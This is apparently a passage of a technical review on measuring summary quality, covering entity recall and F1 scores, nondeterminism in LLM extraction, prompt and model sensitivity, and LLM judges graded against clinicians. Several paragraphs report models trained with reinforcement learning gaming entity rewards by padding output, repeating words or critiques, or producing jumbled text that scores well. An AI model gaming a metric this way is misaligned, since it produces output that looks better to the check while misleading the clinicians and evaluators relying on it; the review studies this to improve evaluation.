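An entity score becomes less reliable when a team uses it to improve the system it measures. Adding an entity to a summary can raise recall but can't lower it, so a team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest recall may be choosing the one that produces the longest summaries.

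*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* uses recall as its main outcome because correct additions are penalized when they are missing from its short reference notes. But its method only adds text, which cannot lower recall, so the rise of about 5% in MedCon recall is weak evidence on its own that the notes improved.

Using F1 instead only partly solves this problem. If each entity can match at most one entity in the other list, F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. Adding an entity therefore raises F1 on average if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1.

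A summarizer could raise its F1 by including diagnoses that are probably wrong. Suppose the summary and the reference each have ten entities and six match, so F1 is 0.6. Adding a correct entity would raise F1 to 14/21, or 0.67, and adding a wrong one would lower it to 12/21, or 0.57. On average, adding an entity raises F1 if it has more than a 30% chance of being correct.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of a text, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. Early experiments with entity rewards went well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Abstractive Question Summarization with Question-aware Semantic Rewards*, Yadav, Gupta and colleagues (2021) rewarded a model for including the key medical entities when it shortened patients' questions, and reported better results than earlier systems. Cao and colleagues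 penalized false entities and found that summaries became more factual.

A more recent experiment shows how this can go wrong. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards for training a model to write chest X-ray reports. RadGraph F1 uses a specialized extractor to measure overlap in medical entities and the relations between them. CheXbert F1 checks the report against a fixed list of findings, and GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with CheXbert and measures of word and meaning overlap.

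| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |

When Gundersen and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1, that score barely improved and the others became much worse. Even training on BERTScore, which doesn't use entities, improved RadGraph F1 more. However, they trained on a strict version of RadGraph F1, which requires relations to match completely, and reported a looser one. The strict version may have rewarded a few stock phrases that were likely to match in full. Padding can't explain the result, because the reports became shorter.

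*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of padding with the same metric. The reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart size and intact bones. A readable report with the same findings scores 0.500, while a jumble that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750. The readable report loses points partly because it uses different words, such as "cardiac silhouette" for the heart. A better matcher would fix that, but it still wouldn't penalize the jumble for being unreadable.

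Guo and colleagues trained one model with RadGraph F1 as the reward and another with BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences. The RadGraph model's RadGraph score improved, but it did worse than the BLEU-4 model on the other measures. Guo and colleagues therefore chose BLEU-4, despite the usual objections to word overlap.

Researchers have seen models pad their answers in related tasks. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words, because extra words made a match more likely and synonyms carried no penalty. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for recall wrote far too many critiques. Switching to F1 helped at first, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critique.

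Padding isn't inevitable. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for covering the right topics, and a reading of 200 of them found no excessive repetition of topic words. The paper attributes this partly to a length penalty.

The most direct test on summaries used an earlier version of CHI's entity index. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025) trained Flan-T5-Large, an older Google model, to summarize meetings, using the index as the reward. Entity F1 was mostly below 0.5 before training and often between 0.6 and 1.0 afterwards. But the index and F1 also became inversely correlated, so summaries with higher rewards tended to have lower F1. If the earlier index calculated over-focus the way CHI does, it would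 have penalized correct entities from the source, which could explain the inverse correlation.

The team entered AutoMin 2025, a competition in summarizing meetings. According to *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), the team's best model got 1.08 out of 5 for adequacy on project meetings, compared with 3.67 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. On sessions of the European Parliament, the scores were 2.96 and 4.78. These results don't show that the reward did harm, because the team used small, older models and didn't enter versions trained without the reward. A GPT model graded the summaries, and its adequacy scores for project meetings had a correlation of only 0.17 with human scores.

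### Combining entity scores with other checks

Entity scores can still find omissions that many other checks miss. Katwe and colleagues compare CHI with MiniCheck, which tests whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. In their example, a bank's financial report mentions $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of a possible recession. A summary that gives only the bank's revenue and interest income gets a perfect MiniCheck score, because everything in it is true. If the reference included the $1.5 billion, an entity recall score that counts amounts of money would fall, and the list of missing entities would include that amount.

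Additional checks can also catch some of the errors in the summaries about Maria. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a review, describes two rewards by Miura and colleagues. One checks for matching entities, and the other also checks for contradictions between the reports, such as a negation that changes a sentence's meaning. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) has one reward for entities alone and adds stricter ones that also depend on how the entities are connected. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three scores of this kind and adds separate rewards for correct clinical findings.

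*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) tested a combined reward, though on medical exam questions instead of summaries. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 59.2% of the questions correctly when trained with overlap in medical concepts as the reward, 66.7% with an LLM judge's grade, and 70.0% with a mixture of the two. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.0%. The mixture's two-point lead over fine-tuning could easily be due to chance, and its three-point lead over the judge alone may be too. Chance is a much less likely explanation for its lead of almost 11 points over concept overlap alone.

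## How the score changes with the prompt and the model

The same summary can get a different entity score when a team rewords the prompt, switches to another model, moves to a newer version of the same model, or runs the scorer again unchanged. Variation between identical runs is the baseline for judging the other three. If rerunning the old prompt changes the score by two points, a two-point change with a new prompt may not be an effect of the new prompt.

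### Running the same prompt twice

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, when the answers should be the same. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that the cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers a model uses to choose each token with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

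A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the results, usually by a tiny amount. If two tokens are almost equally likely, even that can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model.

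*The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large 2025 Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 were identical. Customers of a commercial model can't make this change because the provider runs the servers.

Answers vary more between runs with some models than with others. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of distinct answers at temperature 0 was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both 2024 models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

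*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences matter most for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Models that give short answers are less affected because fewer tokens can change. A list of thirty symptoms has many more tokens than a yes or no, so an extractor is probably less stable than a matcher that gives one-word verdicts.

Few researchers have repeated an extraction and published the result. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), a model listed the entities in one technical document four times. It found 94 and 91 entities at a temperature of 0.2, and 83 and 86 at a temperature of 0. Two runs per setting are too few to establish that the model finds fewer entities at the lower temperature, but they show that the extraction wasn't repeatable even at 0. Equal counts wouldn't have shown that it was, because two lists of the same length can contain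 different entities.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the legal issues and citations from 50 court judgments twice, with the same prompt, model version and random seed and a temperature of 0. The lists from the two runs agreed with an F1 of 78.3% on issues and 73.2% on citations. Two human experts agreed more closely, at 88.1% and 97.1%. Some of the disagreement on citations came from ones the model invented, which differed between runs. The full system normally filters these out.

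If an extractor for summaries were this unstable, and the metric compared only the two lists, a summary identical to its reference would score about 0.78 instead of 1. The drop in score should usually be smaller, because symptoms and names are easier to list consistently than legal issues. GPT-F1 is also somewhat less affected, because its matcher uses the text as well as the list.

The legal model's agreement with the experts on issues was between 72.7% and 83.6%, about the same as its agreement with itself. Some apparent model errors in a single run may therefore be random variation.

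Low temperatures can also make an extractor's output more consistent, but *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that this output sometimes missed details. The paper processed one interview transcript ten times at various temperatures, and a limitation mentioned in the interview appeared in only seven of the results.

Averages over a test set are steadier than single results. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, did the same task three times. Its success rate was always close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. A system's average entity score could be equally stable while the scores of individual summaries vary between runs. That variation matters if a hospital uses the score to decide which summaries a doctor should check.

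### Wording and examples in the prompt

A prompt can change how many entities a model lists, as the annotation guidelines did for Gemini in the study by Kim and colleagues. But guidelines add information, so we can't infer from that result how rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would affect the number of entities.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested this for FActScore, a 2023 metric that splits a text into short claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. One of their examples is the false sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the score depends on how the metric splits the sentence:

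| Claims extracted | Supported |
|---|---|
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2/4 |
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0/2 |
| He was a mathematician | 1/1 |

Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, 6,000 in total, and scored each one with seven splitting methods. GPT-3.5 did the splitting in six of the methods. In the seventh, a grammatical parser split the sentences and GPT-3.5 only rewrote the pieces in readable English. These are old models, but the experiment isolates the effect of splitting better than most later work. The table gives averages over the 12 sets of biographies.

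| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Original FActScore prompt, eight examples | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| Same prompt, two examples | 33.9 | 35.3 |
| Different instruction, same eight examples | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Similar instruction, examples split more finely | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| Prompt from another project, six examples | 20.2 | 33.0 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 33.8 |
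| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1 |

Changing the instruction or the number of examples had little effect on the number of claims GPT-3.5 produced. Splitting the examples more finely had a much larger effect, because the model imitated them. A team that wants a stable entity list should therefore focus more on its worked examples than on the wording of its request.

The averages for the six prompts are close together, even though one prompt produced more than twice as many claims as another. But granularity still affects the scores of individual models. Switching from the prompt that produced the fewest claims to the one that produced the most lowered the score of GPT-4's biographies from 54.8 to 51.1 and raised that of Dolly 12B, a weak model, from 13.9 to 16.5. Changing the prompt can also reverse a close comparison. With the original prompt, Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 46.9 to 43.6,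 but with the prompt that produced the fewest claims, InstructGPT led by 43.2 to 42.8.

The parser was less reliable than the prompts. GPT-4 ranked first with every prompt but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Many of the parser's claims misrepresented the original sentence, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". About 17% of the claims from GPT-4's biographies were not supported by the sentences they came from, compared with 6% for Alpaca 65B. When Wanner and colleagues removed these claims, GPT-4 moved back above Alpaca 65B but stayed behind ChatGPT. Uneven extraction errors had changed the ranking, as in the calculations for entity scores.

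Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore to compare splitting methods. It is the average number of extracted claims per text that the original sentences support. The method with finely split examples scored highest, at 42.3. But Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that a model could get a high score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

Huang's alternative measures completeness, correctness and semantic entropy. Completeness estimates whether the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. Semantic entropy penalizes repetition. It groups claims that imply one another and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of claims in each group. Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39, while four paraphrases of one claim score 0. A model that returns the text without splitting it into claims also scores 0, even though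 its completeness and correctness are perfect.

The checker that computes these scores was 99% accurate on Huang's own test data, which a language model had generated. On MultiNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs labelled by people, it was 72% accurate, worse than all four general-purpose checkers in the comparison. The three definitions are useful, but a team would need to test the checker on the team's own texts before trusting the scores.

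Rewording the prompt can also affect the matcher. The closest evidence comes from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), though it tested LLM judges' verdicts, not entity extraction. The study gave 25 models 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two answers. Each item had two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

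The models also answered identical prompts twice, so the researchers could subtract run-to-run variation. The table shows how often five of the models gave the same verdict both times.

| Model | Truth, same prompt | Truth, reworded | Coherence, same prompt | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.902 | 0.840 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.916 | 0.736 |
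| Kimi K3 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.998 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.670 | 0.616 |

Rewording the prompt seems to reduce DeepSeek's agreement only slightly on the coherence task, but DeepSeek already contradicted itself on a third of the prompts when the wording was unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded such cases from their averages. In the remaining cases, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for truth, 0.045 for choosing answers and 0.034 for choosing passages. Only the first two losses were clearly above 0.02, the smallest loss they considered important, after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

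Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to high or low cut the loss by 59%. A matcher that decides whether an entity is present is more like the truth task, where rewording changed about 6 verdicts in 100. If all of those changes went in the same direction, recall would move by about 6 points. Changes in both directions would mostly cancel in the average but could still affect the scores of single summaries.

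These figures warrant caution because nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, and because the study included no OpenAI models.

The software used to call a model can affect how consistent its ratings are, even when the prompt and model stay the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of coherence ratings when the researchers called it directly. Agreement fell to 68.4% inside an agent program that sent 50 items at a time and didn't allow a temperature setting.

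*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of a benchmark's prompts, but satisfied all ten prompts in a set of close variants only about 78% of the time. The drop mostly reflects how hard it is to succeed ten times in a row, so it is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. If GPT-5 had failed each variant independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). Some variants also changed the task, for example by asking for a different number of words.

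### Changing the model

Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, gave the same prompt to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Each model split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into atomic facts. GPT-4o then checked the facts against the notes to measure precision, the share of extracted facts that the note supported, and recall, the share of the note's sentences that the extracted facts fully supported.

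| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Facts per sentence, procedure notes | Precision, procedure notes | Recall, procedure notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.45 | 98.5 | 78.7 |
| o1-mini | 1.55 | 1.45 | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 1.12 | 95.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.89 | 84.2 | 49.4 |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama. Such a gap can arise because one model omits content or because the other splits the text more finely. Llama clearly omitted a lot, extracting facts from only about 20% of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries, and it sometimes got stuck in endless loops. On discharge summaries, o1-mini also produced 19% more facts than GPT-4o, but their F1 scores were almost identical, at 86.7 and 86.8, so those two models seem to have covered about the same content in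 pieces of different sizes.

The settings may also have contributed. Munnangi and colleagues let o1-mini generate up to 16,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the other models 4,000. The discharge summaries averaged about 2,250 tokens and some had more than 7,000, so a list that restated every fact as a full sentence could have been cut off at the token limit. The temperatures also differed, because o1-mini accepted only a temperature of 1.

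Medical experts examined the output for 20 notes and found only one of 20 decompositions complete. A single missing detail was enough to fail, but for some long notes, a model extracted more than 200 facts and still missed content. The experts judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, along with 96% of Gemini's and 45% of Llama's. They didn't fully review o1-mini.

GPT-4o was both an extractor and the checker, so Munnangi and colleagues compared its verdicts with experts' labels on 1,036 pairs of texts. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.96, but a checker that accepted every pair would have had a precision of about 0.70, because about 70% of the pairs were supported. GPT-4o's specificity was 64.7%, so it accepted more than a third of the unsupported statements.

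At those error rates, the formula for matcher errors gives a precision of about 63% for a list of facts that is 45% correct. This probably explains part of the difference between the experts' verdict on Llama and its precision of 84% on procedure and nursing notes, and the choice of notes the experts read may explain the rest. GPT-4o could also have favoured its own facts. Its F1 on procedure notes was only 0.3 points above o1-mini's, so even a slight bias could have changed which model came first.

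Weighting the sentences differently also changed the models' ranking. When Munnangi and colleagues gave more weight to sentences with more facts, o1-mini moved ahead of GPT-4o on procedure notes, 95.4 to 95.0.

Some of these results should apply to entities, because a model that skips most of a note's sentences will also miss the entities in them. The models' fact counts differed most on discharge summaries, the longest notes, and least on nursing notes, the shortest, so a change of extractor is most likely to change an entity score on long texts.

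Granularity should be a smaller problem for entities than for claims because the words in the text limit the choices. The Babbage sentence can produce one, two or four claims, but its only obvious entities are Babbage and, if the metric counts nationalities, "French". A phrase such as "nausea and vomiting" could still count as one entity or two. FActScore extracts claims from only one text, while GPT-F1 extracts entities from both the summary and the reference, so if a new model splits both texts more finely, some of the effect should cancel.

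This doesn't make entity scores more trustworthy than fact scores overall. Munnangi and colleagues also tried the entity metric RadGraph F1 and report that it matched the experts' judgments of factuality poorly, though they give no figures.

### Newer versions and retired models

A team may have to change models. Wanner and colleagues replaced text-davinci-003, the original FActScore extractor, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the cheaper model OpenAI recommended in its place. They could then compare their scores with the published ones for the same biographies.

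| Biographies written by | Published score | Score with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| Alpaca 65B | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| InstructGPT | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 40.7 | 34.1 |

The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.98 across all 12 sets of biographies, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 swapped places at the top. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't make the scores comparable, since ChatGPT's score fell by 8.2 points while InstructGPT's rose by 1.9. Other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to these changes, but a team that compared a new score with the published table would face the same problem.

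Newer versions don't always cause large changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) varied the judge while keeping the judged texts the same. It tested four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four successive releases of MiniMax (M2 to M2.7). The judge chose the better of two answers on three datasets and graded single answers on a fourth. Like *JudgeSense*, this study tested verdicts, not extraction.

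Accuracy on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult dataset, rose from 0.463 with the smallest Qwen model to 0.617 with the next size up. Results on a dataset of ordinary chatbot answers also improved by a statistically reliable amount at that step, but no other step was reliable on any dataset. On PandaLM, another set of paired answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.769, slightly below the smallest model's 0.779. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 0.022 on the paired datasets.

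Judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was right on 85.7% of the PandaLM pairs. If another judge were equally accurate but wrong on completely different pairs, the two would disagree on 28.6% of the pairs. Switching to an equally accurate matcher could therefore change which system ranks first.

M2.7 also changed its verdict on 14.7% of LLMBar pairs when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. An entity matcher doesn't choose between two answers, so it may not have this bias, but the order of a long entity list could conceivably affect its results.

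In one of their experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first answer. The researchers hadn't saved the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate came from this rule. An entity scorer can fail in the same way if a new model formats its list differently. If the program treats the unreadable list as empty, recall falls even though the model found the entities.

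Some model names don't identify a fixed version. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), a small test of entity recognition, used "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. The paper gives the date of the test, the temperature and the prompt, which is more than many papers give, but it reports a single run, and the model name alone doesn't determine which version produced it. Munnangi and colleagues name a fixed version, Gemini-1.5-Flash-002.

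Scores from different prompts or model versions are therefore not comparable unless the team rescores the old outputs. Suppose last year's summarizer had an entity recall of 0.72, and this year's has 0.76 with a newer extractor. If last year's saved summaries get 0.78 with the newer extractor, the new summarizer is 0.02 behind, even though the original scores put it 0.04 ahead. The team also has to extract the reference entities again, because the old list came from the old model. Rescoring doesn't remove uneven errors, but it ensures that both systems are scored with the same extractor.

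This is only possible if the team has kept the summaries, references and source texts. It needn't cost much. Munnangi and colleagues paid $264 to split all their notes with GPT-4o and about $10,163 for 987,266 checks, or roughly one cent each. At that rate, checking 20 entities in each direction for 200 summaries would cost about $80.

If the model behind a published score is no longer available, rescoring the summaries with another model can't confirm or refute that score. For example, if the GPT-F1 prompts produced different scores on a current model from those Nair and colleagues reported, the difference could come from the model or from an error in the original work. A team can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy of the weights. The team should still record the hardware and software, because a different chip or software version can change the results of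 the same calculation, according to Thinking Machines.

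## Asking a language model to grade the whole summary

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and a description of a good summary, then returns a grade or picks the better of two summaries. It doesn't need a list of entities. Because it reads whole sentences, it could in principle catch all four errors in the summaries about Maria, even though those summaries all got perfect entity scores.

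### From a rubric to a grade

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, described an early and influential judge that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It grades one quality at a time, such as coherence, in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a short description of the task and defines the quality on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, a coherent summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be just "a heap of related information".
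2. The model turns this rubric into more detailed instructions, such as finding the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a clear order.
3. A program combines the rubric, the instructions, the article and the summary in one prompt, which ends with a blank space for the grade.
4. The model fills in a grade, and the program averages the grades it could have given, weighted by their probabilities.

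Without the last step, many summaries would tie, because models usually answer in whole numbers and often favour one of them, such as 3. If p(s) is the probability of grade s, then:

Score = Σ p(s) × s

GPT-4 didn't output these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of answers giving each grade as its probability. If two answers were 1, seven were 2, eight were 3 and three were 4, the score would be 52/20, or 2.6.

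One of their examples is an article about a row between Paul Merson and the Tottenham midfielder Andros Townsend, who came on with seven minutes left in a 0-0 draw with Burnley. The summary wrongly says that Merson came on, and G-Eval gives it 2.59 for coherence. An entity score could miss this mistake, but the 2.59 alone doesn't show whether the summary names the wrong player or is just badly organized.

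Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles with human ratings for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. With GPT-4, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.514, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1 and 0.225 for BERTScore. Asking GPT-4 for a grade without the rubric or the instructions gave 0.479. The full procedure with GPT-3.5 gave 0.401, so the choice of model mattered more than the procedure.

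### Choosing between two summaries

A judge can also compare two summaries and estimate the probability that one is better. The estimate often depends on which summary comes first, so *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities from both orders. If a judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first, the average is 60%.

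Even after this correction, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can fit all three choices. Qian and colleagues count how often such loops occur, which measures a judge's consistency without any human labels. They also combine several judges in a model where the probability that judge k prefers summary i to summary j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two summaries, and σₖ is larger for a less reliable judge, whose choices get less weight. This model ranked texts better than simple averaging did. However, it learns reliability only from the judges' choices. If most judges share a preference for long summaries, they will agree with each other, and the bias will be undetectable from the data.

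### Agreement with clinicians

The most favourable medical result comes from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Its judges used PDSQI-9, a rubric with nine items: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and stigmatizing. The last is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language, and the others have five-point scales. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains that older rubrics for medical notes often don't suit text written by language models.

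Each summary covered a patient's last three to five encounters with the health system. Seven physicians had graded 200 summaries between them, and Croxford and colleagues kept 40 for the final test. Each language-model judge graded each summary seven times, and the researchers compared its median grades with the physicians' medians. The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, with five worked examples in its prompt. Its intraclass correlation with the physicians was 0.818 on this task and 0.710 on a second task with 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses.

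An *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things graded, and how much from disagreement between the raters. The version used here is:

ICC(3,k) = (MS_items − MS_error) / MS_items

MS_items measures how much the average score varies from item to item. MS_error measures how much the gap between the raters varies. If the gap is always the same, MS_error is 0 and the intraclass correlation is 1. For example, physicians might grade three summaries 2, 3 and 4 while a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is then 1, although every grade from the judge is one point too high. Missing a constant gap matters here because o3-mini's grades typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher.

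The k means that the figure describes the average of k raters, which is more reliable than a single rater. If the two medians count as two raters, 0.818 corresponds to about 0.69 between them. The physicians' figure was 0.867, but with seven raters that corresponds to only about 0.48 between two individual physicians. The judge did well by this measure, though medians of seven grades are steadier than single grades.

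The 95% confidence interval was 0.772 to 0.854, which is too narrow for 40 separate scores. The researchers therefore probably pooled the grades for most or all of the nine items, and pooling can make agreement look better. Suppose the physicians and the judge both give almost every summary 5 for "comprehensible" and 2 for "synthesized". The intraclass correlation will be high even if the judge can't tell which summaries are better.

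A pilot study in Moscow had much less success with LLM judges. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) used six open models to produce 180 summaries of 30 health records for radiologists. Medical experts and two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 24B, graded the summaries. The researchers dropped Qwen from the main comparison because its grades correlated less well with the experts' than Mistral's did.

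| Experts' criterion | Correlation with BERTScore | Correlation with Mistral's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.610 | 0.585 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.406 | 0.224 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.377 | 0.247 |
| Hallucinations | 0.226 | 0.217 |

BERTScore was ahead on every row, but only slightly on relevance and hallucinations. It had the advantage of comparing each summary with a reference written by clinicians, which the judges seem not to have had. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that Mistral did worse because it is a general-purpose model, they ran a compressed version of it, and the records were long.

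The same group tested six judges on these summaries in a follow-up, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026). The highest agreement with the experts was for Mistral's relevance grades, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.76. This is not directly comparable to Croxford and colleagues' 0.818, because Kendall's coefficient is about 0.5 for two raters whose rankings are unrelated. A coefficient of 0.76 is equivalent to a rank correlation of roughly 0.52.

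In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 24 to 235 billion parameters as judges on German hospital texts. For each format, they chose a judge that agreed well with the experts and calculated what would change if it replaced the experts.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
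|---|---|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of medical reports, 97 of nursing records | 57.2% of grades changed | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choice between two | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Error or no error | 710 passages from letters to cancer patients | 10.2% of serious errors missed | 5–18% |

The judge that missed only 10.2% of serious errors also raised many false alarms. Another judge missed 87% of them.

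Yet on the summaries of medical reports, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts was between 0.62 and 0.87. The measure, Gwet's AC2, gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights Pakull and colleagues used, a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 1 − (1/4)², or 94% agreement, before the correction for chance. A judge can therefore disagree with the experts on more than half of the grades and still get a high coefficient. Pakull and colleagues mostly reproduced the strong agreement reported in English studies, so their results conflict with those studies less than one would expect from the headline figures.

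A likely reason for the low correlations in the pilot study is that its judges were weaker models. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B reached an intraclass correlation of only 0.332 before extra training, while o3-mini reached 0.818 on the same kind of summaries. Language may also have contributed, since the Moscow records were in Russian. Generous grading can't explain the low correlations, because adding a point to every grade leaves a correlation unchanged. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better.

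Using several judges doesn't always help. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, mostly on answers to questions. Pakull and colleagues found no such benefit from a majority vote of three models. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss their grades, the intraclass correlation fell to 0.768. In one case, a single o3-mini gave a summary 3 for organization, the same as the physicians' median. In the group, two copies each gave it 5, and a third accepted that grade because the other two agreed.

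### Which summaries are hard to judge

A judge can agree with people on average and still have trouble with different summaries than people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 17 open models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The models graded all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four qualities, and the human grades came from three experts and five crowdworkers.

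Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the human grades and another to the judges' grades. It assumes that the odds of a grade of c + 1 instead of c depend on four things:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = summary's quality − rater's strictness − strictness on this criterion − difficulty of reaching grade c + 1

The model then predicts each grade. Cong and colleagues call its average error for a given summary and criterion *residual hardness*. If the model predicts that two raters will both give a 4, and they give 2 and 5, the errors are 2 and 1, so the residual hardness is 1.5. A high value means the raters' grades for that summary and criterion are erratic, even after allowing for strict and lenient raters.

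The judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the human estimates, but for residual hardness it was only 0.09. Leaving out the crowdworkers and the ten smallest models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. Some of this weakness may be noise, since three experts give only a rough estimate of how hard one summary is to grade. But noise alone wouldn't explain why the differences follow a pattern:

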